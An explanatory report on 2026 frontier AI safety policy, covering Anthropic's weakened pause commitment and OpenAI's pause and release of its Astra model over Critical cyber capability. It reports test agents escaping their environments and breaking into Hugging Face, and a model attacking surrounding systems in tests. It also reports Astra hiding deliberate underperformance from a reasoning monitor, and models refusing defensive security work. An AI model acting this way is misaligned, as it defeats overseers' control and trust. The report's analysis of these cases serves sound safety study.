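| 3.4 | 8 July | Revises the AI research threshold again; requires Anthropic to show unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees, instead of all staff with regular clearance |

None of them restored the old commitment. In version 3.4, Anthropic writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even in cases the policy doesn't list. Anthropic had described the corresponding change in April as a clarification, because it had always been free to pause.

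Anthropic had said in April, before the May revision, that it would probably change the wording of the novel-weapons threshold. It acknowledged that, on a very literal reading, Claude Mythos Preview and many other models already gave attackers "significant help".

### The criticism

The most prominent criticism came on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic went public. In *The MisAnthropic Statement*, the signatories accuse the company of racing to build self-improving AI even as it warns that such AI could escape human control. They add that it "has quietly weakened its safety pledges" and conclude that it "is not a safe AI company". *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the organisers also cited the February decision to drop unilateral commitments to pause.

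The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, led the effort. The statement had more than 1,000 signatures within a week, according to the organisation's newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The signatories include people who agree on little else, such as Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long warned about advanced AI, and Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns for faster AI development. Some signatories, including xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin, have ties to competitors.

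The charge that Anthropic weakened its pledges is correct about the pause. The word "quietly" is unfair to the February rewrite, which Anthropic announced publicly and explained at length, but it better fits the 2025 changes to the definition of ASL-4 and the exclusion of insiders. The statement is also too short to address Anthropic's argument that a company pausing alone might make the world less safe. A critic could reply that a promise to pause is most useful when it is hard to keep, and that Anthropic withdrew its promise before having to keep it.

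Twelve days later, Anthropic postponed the general release of its next frontier models anyway, because its misuse classifiers were not good enough for them, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). It also restricted its employees' use of one model while it improved its monitoring. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, called such delays costly and said this one could last beyond January.

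In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for laws that would slow AI development, but still rejects a halt as "both infeasible and undesirable". *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose on news of the delay, so investors did not seem to mind it.

The delay is good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes hold back a model without having promised to. The delay may also go beyond what the old commitment required, because hacking was among the company's concerns and its 2025 policy had no formal threshold for cyberattacks. But Anthropic chose the length of the delay and will decide when the classifiers are good enough to end it.

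## OpenAI pauses work on Astra in August 2026

On 7 August 2026, almost four months before Anthropic postponed its models, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, its next major model, had reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements.

OpenAI's reasoning was the same as in the precautionary activations of 2025, but it restricted the model's development as well as its release, and lost time as a result. On 1 September, 25 days later, the company concluded that Astra had crossed the threshold. It released the model with new safeguards on 3 September.

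### The Critical threshold in cybersecurity

A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity, the upper threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, by meeting either of two conditions:

- With suitable tools but no human help, it can produce working "zero-day exploits", from minor to severe, against a large number of hardened systems that people depend on. A zero-day exploit is an attack through a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about, and a hardened system is one with strong defences.
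- It can devise and carry out new strategies for attacking hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI rated a model High if it could make existing dangers worse, and Critical if it could create dangers with "no ready precedent". OpenAI feared that one actor with a Critical cyber model could cause a catastrophe by hacking military or industrial systems, or OpenAI's own infrastructure.

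Unlike a High model, a Critical one needs safeguards against harm during development, even if no one plans to release it. Doubt about the Critical threshold therefore affected Astra's training and testing, whereas doubt about the High threshold in 2025 had little effect on how models were trained or tested.

If a model reached Critical, the framework required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Models "forecasted to reach" Critical needed additional safeguards during development but not a complete stop. On 7 August OpenAI did not know which rule applied to Astra. A partial pause was a fair way to apply the text, though a more cautious company could have stopped all work on the model until it knew.

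### Two causes for the slowdown

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that the company reached its conclusion the night before the announcement, based on experts' assessments and a few days of internal tests. OpenAI had rated every earlier model, including its flagship at the time, GPT-5.6 Sol, High at most.

OpenAI was already slowing down because its test agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. It responded with a two-week halt to some of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Astra took no part in the break-in, but the halt included some of its training.

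In the same week as the Astra announcement, Michael Dalton of OpenAI's technical staff told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI's account of 18 August, describes the two causes together, and the resulting measures overlap. The table below separates them as far as OpenAI's statements allow.

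| Work held back | Reason | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Research runs in which models could execute code or use tools with internet access | Hugging Face incident | OpenAI soon restored a limited version, then reviewed each type of work separately |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Hugging Face incident | Smaller-scale work continued after two weeks, under stricter controls |
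| Astra work that fell short of the new security requirements | Possible Critical capability | Some resumed, but a significant number of workloads were still on hold on 18 August |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Higher requirements for safety, security and evidence of alignment, after both events | Restarted on 28 August |
| Some smaller experimental training runs | No single reason given | Still on hold on 1 September |

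OpenAI also began to require monitoring for all reinforcement learning and testing with tools on any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. On 7 August it extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools because of the model's possible Critical capability.

OpenAI estimated that this monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing work it covers, with wide variation between tasks. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) overstates this as "a fifth of the machine", since the 20% is a share of the computing OpenAI uses to run the monitored models, not of all the computing it owns.

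OpenAI also wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but quantified neither. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features* that a spokesperson told reporters Astra's release had slipped by "a certain number of weeks", partly because of the halt after the Hugging Face incident and partly because OpenAI then took extra time to make the launch safe. OpenAI had not announced a release date, so outsiders can't tell how much of the delay came from the Critical finding alone. Still, no developer had reported any delay to the models it safeguarded as a precaution in 2025.

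### The evidence that settled the question

OpenAI published no scores on 7 August. The first appeared on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026), which announced the Critical designation. Many more followed two days later in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI suspected that the model remembered some of the flaws from its training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and succeeded by recalling a different one. OpenAI therefore built a new version with 20 serious flaws that became public only after Astra's training data ended. Astra did far better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

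The tests closest to the definition of Critical used real, widely deployed software in a laboratory. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the source code and standard tools, and supervised it for safety without contributing any ideas. The model could divide the work among up to 64 subagents. It compromised a browser after 29 hours, but the experts found this copy lacked some of the usual protections. They asked Astra to try the official release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. It also broke the security of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

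Other results from OpenAI and the security company Irregular point in the same direction.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing programs without their source code (up to four attempts) | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Defeating software like that in OpenAI's own systems | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| Irregular: finding and exploiting flaws in real products | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| Irregular: the "Elite" challenges in that set | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
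| Irregular: long attack scenarios, average success | 27% | 59% |

Irregular's results also include the main evidence against the Critical designation. Astra found new flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The definition of Critical requires success against many hardened systems, and OpenAI's experts had reported success against two.

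Several things could explain the difference. Irregular tested Astra without internet access, whereas OpenAI gave it web access and a great deal of time. They may also have defined "fully hardened" differently. Astra's failure on all seven Elite challenges is weak evidence by itself, because a model with a 35% chance of solving each one would still fail them all about one time in twenty. The difficulty labels also don't closely match what models find hard. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the Easy challenges and 17% of the Hard ones.

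OpenAI still had to use judgement, mainly about how many systems count as "many". In 2025 it had kept its coding models below High in cybersecurity because their results weren't consistent enough, but for Astra it accepted mixed results as enough for a higher threshold. Even so, the designation is much better supported than any of the biological ones, because Astra had done what the threshold describes, at least against some targets.

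That is also the most likely reason OpenAI could answer the question in 25 days. A company can test whether a model can break into a real browser on an isolated computer, and report any flaw to the browser's maker, without hurting anyone. Biology has no equally realistic rule-in evaluation. OpenAI also had a strong motive to find out, because so much research was on hold.

The same system card left Astra's biological risk unresolved. Astra scored above OpenAI's indicative thresholds on three of four biological tests, two of which the company was considering retiring because models had begun to score too high on them. OpenAI wrote that it would treat the model as High as a precaution, and that laboratory studies might change its assessment. It had said much the same since ChatGPT agent, more than a year earlier.

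Astra was also the first of these cases in which the developer later confirmed that the same model had the capability, so the restrictions of 7 August turned out to be needed. Neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind appears to have published such a finding for a model it safeguarded as a precaution in 2025.

### Two routes to harm

OpenAI planned its safeguards around two ways Astra could cause severe harm. Malicious people could use it to attack well-protected systems, or the model could take unauthorised actions itself, such as breaking into a system nobody had asked it to touch. The second could happen inside the company as well as outside, because a model can act without permission during training or testing.

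Although the threshold measures only hacking ability, it triggered safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI required monitoring for misaligned actions, made new versions of Astra pass alignment tests before staff could use them, and at first limited how widely staff could use them as coding agents. When it released Astra, OpenAI added similar monitoring for customers whose tasks involve tools.

In February, OpenAI had argued that its first High cyber model did not need misalignment safeguards because the model lacked long-range autonomy. For Astra, OpenAI cited the model's "ability to act autonomously" as part of the reason its framework required safeguards even for internal use.

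No finding of misalignment in Astra prompted the pause, and OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date. One test, modelled on the Hugging Face incident, gave a model very hard tasks and the chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the tasks. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of runs and Astra in none. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a reminder that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

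OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a summary from release day, acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol because Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning. When OpenAI told both models to answer badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide that they were doing so, a monitor reading their reasoning caught nearly every case from GPT-5.6 Sol but fewer than 11% of Astra's.

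OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". Holding back makes a model look less dangerous than it is, so this does not cast doubt on the Critical designation. It matters more for OpenAI's judgements that Astra had not reached the Critical threshold in biology or the High threshold in AI self-improvement, because both depend on low or moderate scores. There is no sign that Astra held back on those tests of its own accord, but OpenAI would have had trouble noticing.

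### The terms of release

The Safety Advisory Group reviewed the safeguards and OpenAI's leaders approved the launch, following the same procedure as in 2025. On 3 September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public without its most advanced cybersecurity abilities. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* describes a model that would help with defensive work, such as reviewing code for security problems, but would not create exploits.

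A small group of testers, including the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, had fuller access from the start. OpenAI planned to extend this access through Daybreak Blue, a programme for vetted defenders, once it was satisfied with how the model performed.

Astra refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Forlini points out that Astra complied with the other 8.5%. That is a fair concern for a model at this level, although OpenAI deliberately made the attempts hard and the released product has further layers of protection.

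OpenAI warned that the safeguards could also slow or stop customers' legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security, and that it expected more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted. Over-cautious models can hurt defenders in particular. Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models against the July attack, but they refused, and Hugging Face said this forced it to turn to an open Chinese model, according to Forlini.

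### The British test

On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published test results that support OpenAI's designation. It had built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with stronger security than its earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the model OpenAI released in September and a later version both broke into the network in every completed run without human help, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

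GPT-6 Astra succeeded in its first 11 runs before an unrelated fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). This suggests a true success rate of at least 76% on this network, at 95% confidence. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, the fastest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

This result bears on the second condition for Critical, attacking a hardened target from start to finish, which OpenAI's browser and operating-system tests had covered less directly. But the test covered only one network, and the conditions favoured the models. As Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes, AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching, and a mistake in the set-up gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The result therefore reveals a lot about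 the model's abilities but little about what an ordinary customer could do with it.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now, as Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

### The argument over the pause

Boaz Barak, who had defended OpenAI's caution over ChatGPT agent, wrote that he was "proud that we are erring on the side of caution". Axios wrote that OpenAI might be the first leading developer to commit to slowing one of its own models because of cyber concerns, and contrasted this with Anthropic's decision in February to drop its commitment to pause. A White House official said that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration that it planned to delay the release.

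OpenAI had also restricted its own researchers, which is harder to dismiss as a symbolic gesture than filtering customers' questions. It paused training on its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August.

Critics could reply that OpenAI had little choice after July. In *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, Constantin (2026) observes that OpenAI's test agents had escaped their environments at least three times in the three weeks before the announcement, with safeguards deliberately lowered. Such escapes give a company reason to stop and repair its systems whatever its framework requires. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI maintained that the changes were part of a broader tightening and not simply a reaction to the Hugging Face breach. The timing makes it hard to tell how far OpenAI would have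 gone in response to Astra alone.

The July incident is also a problem for precautionary triggers, which work only if the developer suspects that a model may be dangerous. The model that escaped was not under the monitoring that might have caught it. Constantin reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI learned of the break-in only a week later. It suspected Astra and restricted it in time, but it had not suspected the model that caused harm.

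Based on later testing, OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident. If so, OpenAI had safeguards that could have stopped the agents but was not using them during testing. That fits the argument for applying safeguards throughout development, as OpenAI then did with Astra.

Another complaint is that outsiders had to take the announcement on trust. OpenAI gave no evidence on 7 August, published its first scores on 1 September and released the model on 3 September. Outsiders therefore had two days to examine the case for launching a model at the highest danger level in OpenAI's framework. However, OpenAI had disclosed its suspicion the day after forming it. Waiting for publishable results would have kept the public uninformed for longer, and some details had to stay secret while software makers fixed the flaws.

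Astra also went from a possible Critical model to a public product in only 27 days. One explanation is that OpenAI had been strengthening its cyber safeguards with each release since February, so much of the work was already complete. Another is that it did not set the standard very high. Outsiders can't easily tell which is right, because OpenAI decided for itself when the safeguards were sufficient and published only a summary of its reasoning. The company also had commercial reasons to move quickly. Forlini describes defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue for OpenAI, and those customers can see from a Critical rating that the model is very good at the job.

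### OpenAI's framework since August

In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update its framework before any of its models reached Critical, but it had not done so when it designated Astra. It was still applying the 2025 definition, and the framework still called for halting development until the company had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard.

By then OpenAI had described the safeguards it was using for Astra in some detail, and it can argue that this counted as specifying them. But it had not published a general standard for judging whether those safeguards were enough, or what the next Critical model would need. This was the rule's weakest point, because OpenAI could satisfy it by deciding that whatever it had built was adequate.

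On 18 August OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework to cover training as well as deployment, and to better reflect what future models can do and where they operate. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case like those used in aviation or nuclear power, though OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" and was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

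Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI had to protect a model to the Critical standard during development only once it had reason to think the model had reached Critical capability. If every large training run first required a safety argument, OpenAI would have to make one even for a model that nobody suspected of being that capable, like the one that broke into Hugging Face.

OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version of the framework by early December. Its statement of 18 November, *Managing frontier AI risk*, covers safeguards from research through internal use to public release, so the company's practice now goes further than its written rules. OpenAI has also promised policy proposals on "pacing the frontier", which *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes as a combination of collective action among developers and government intervention.
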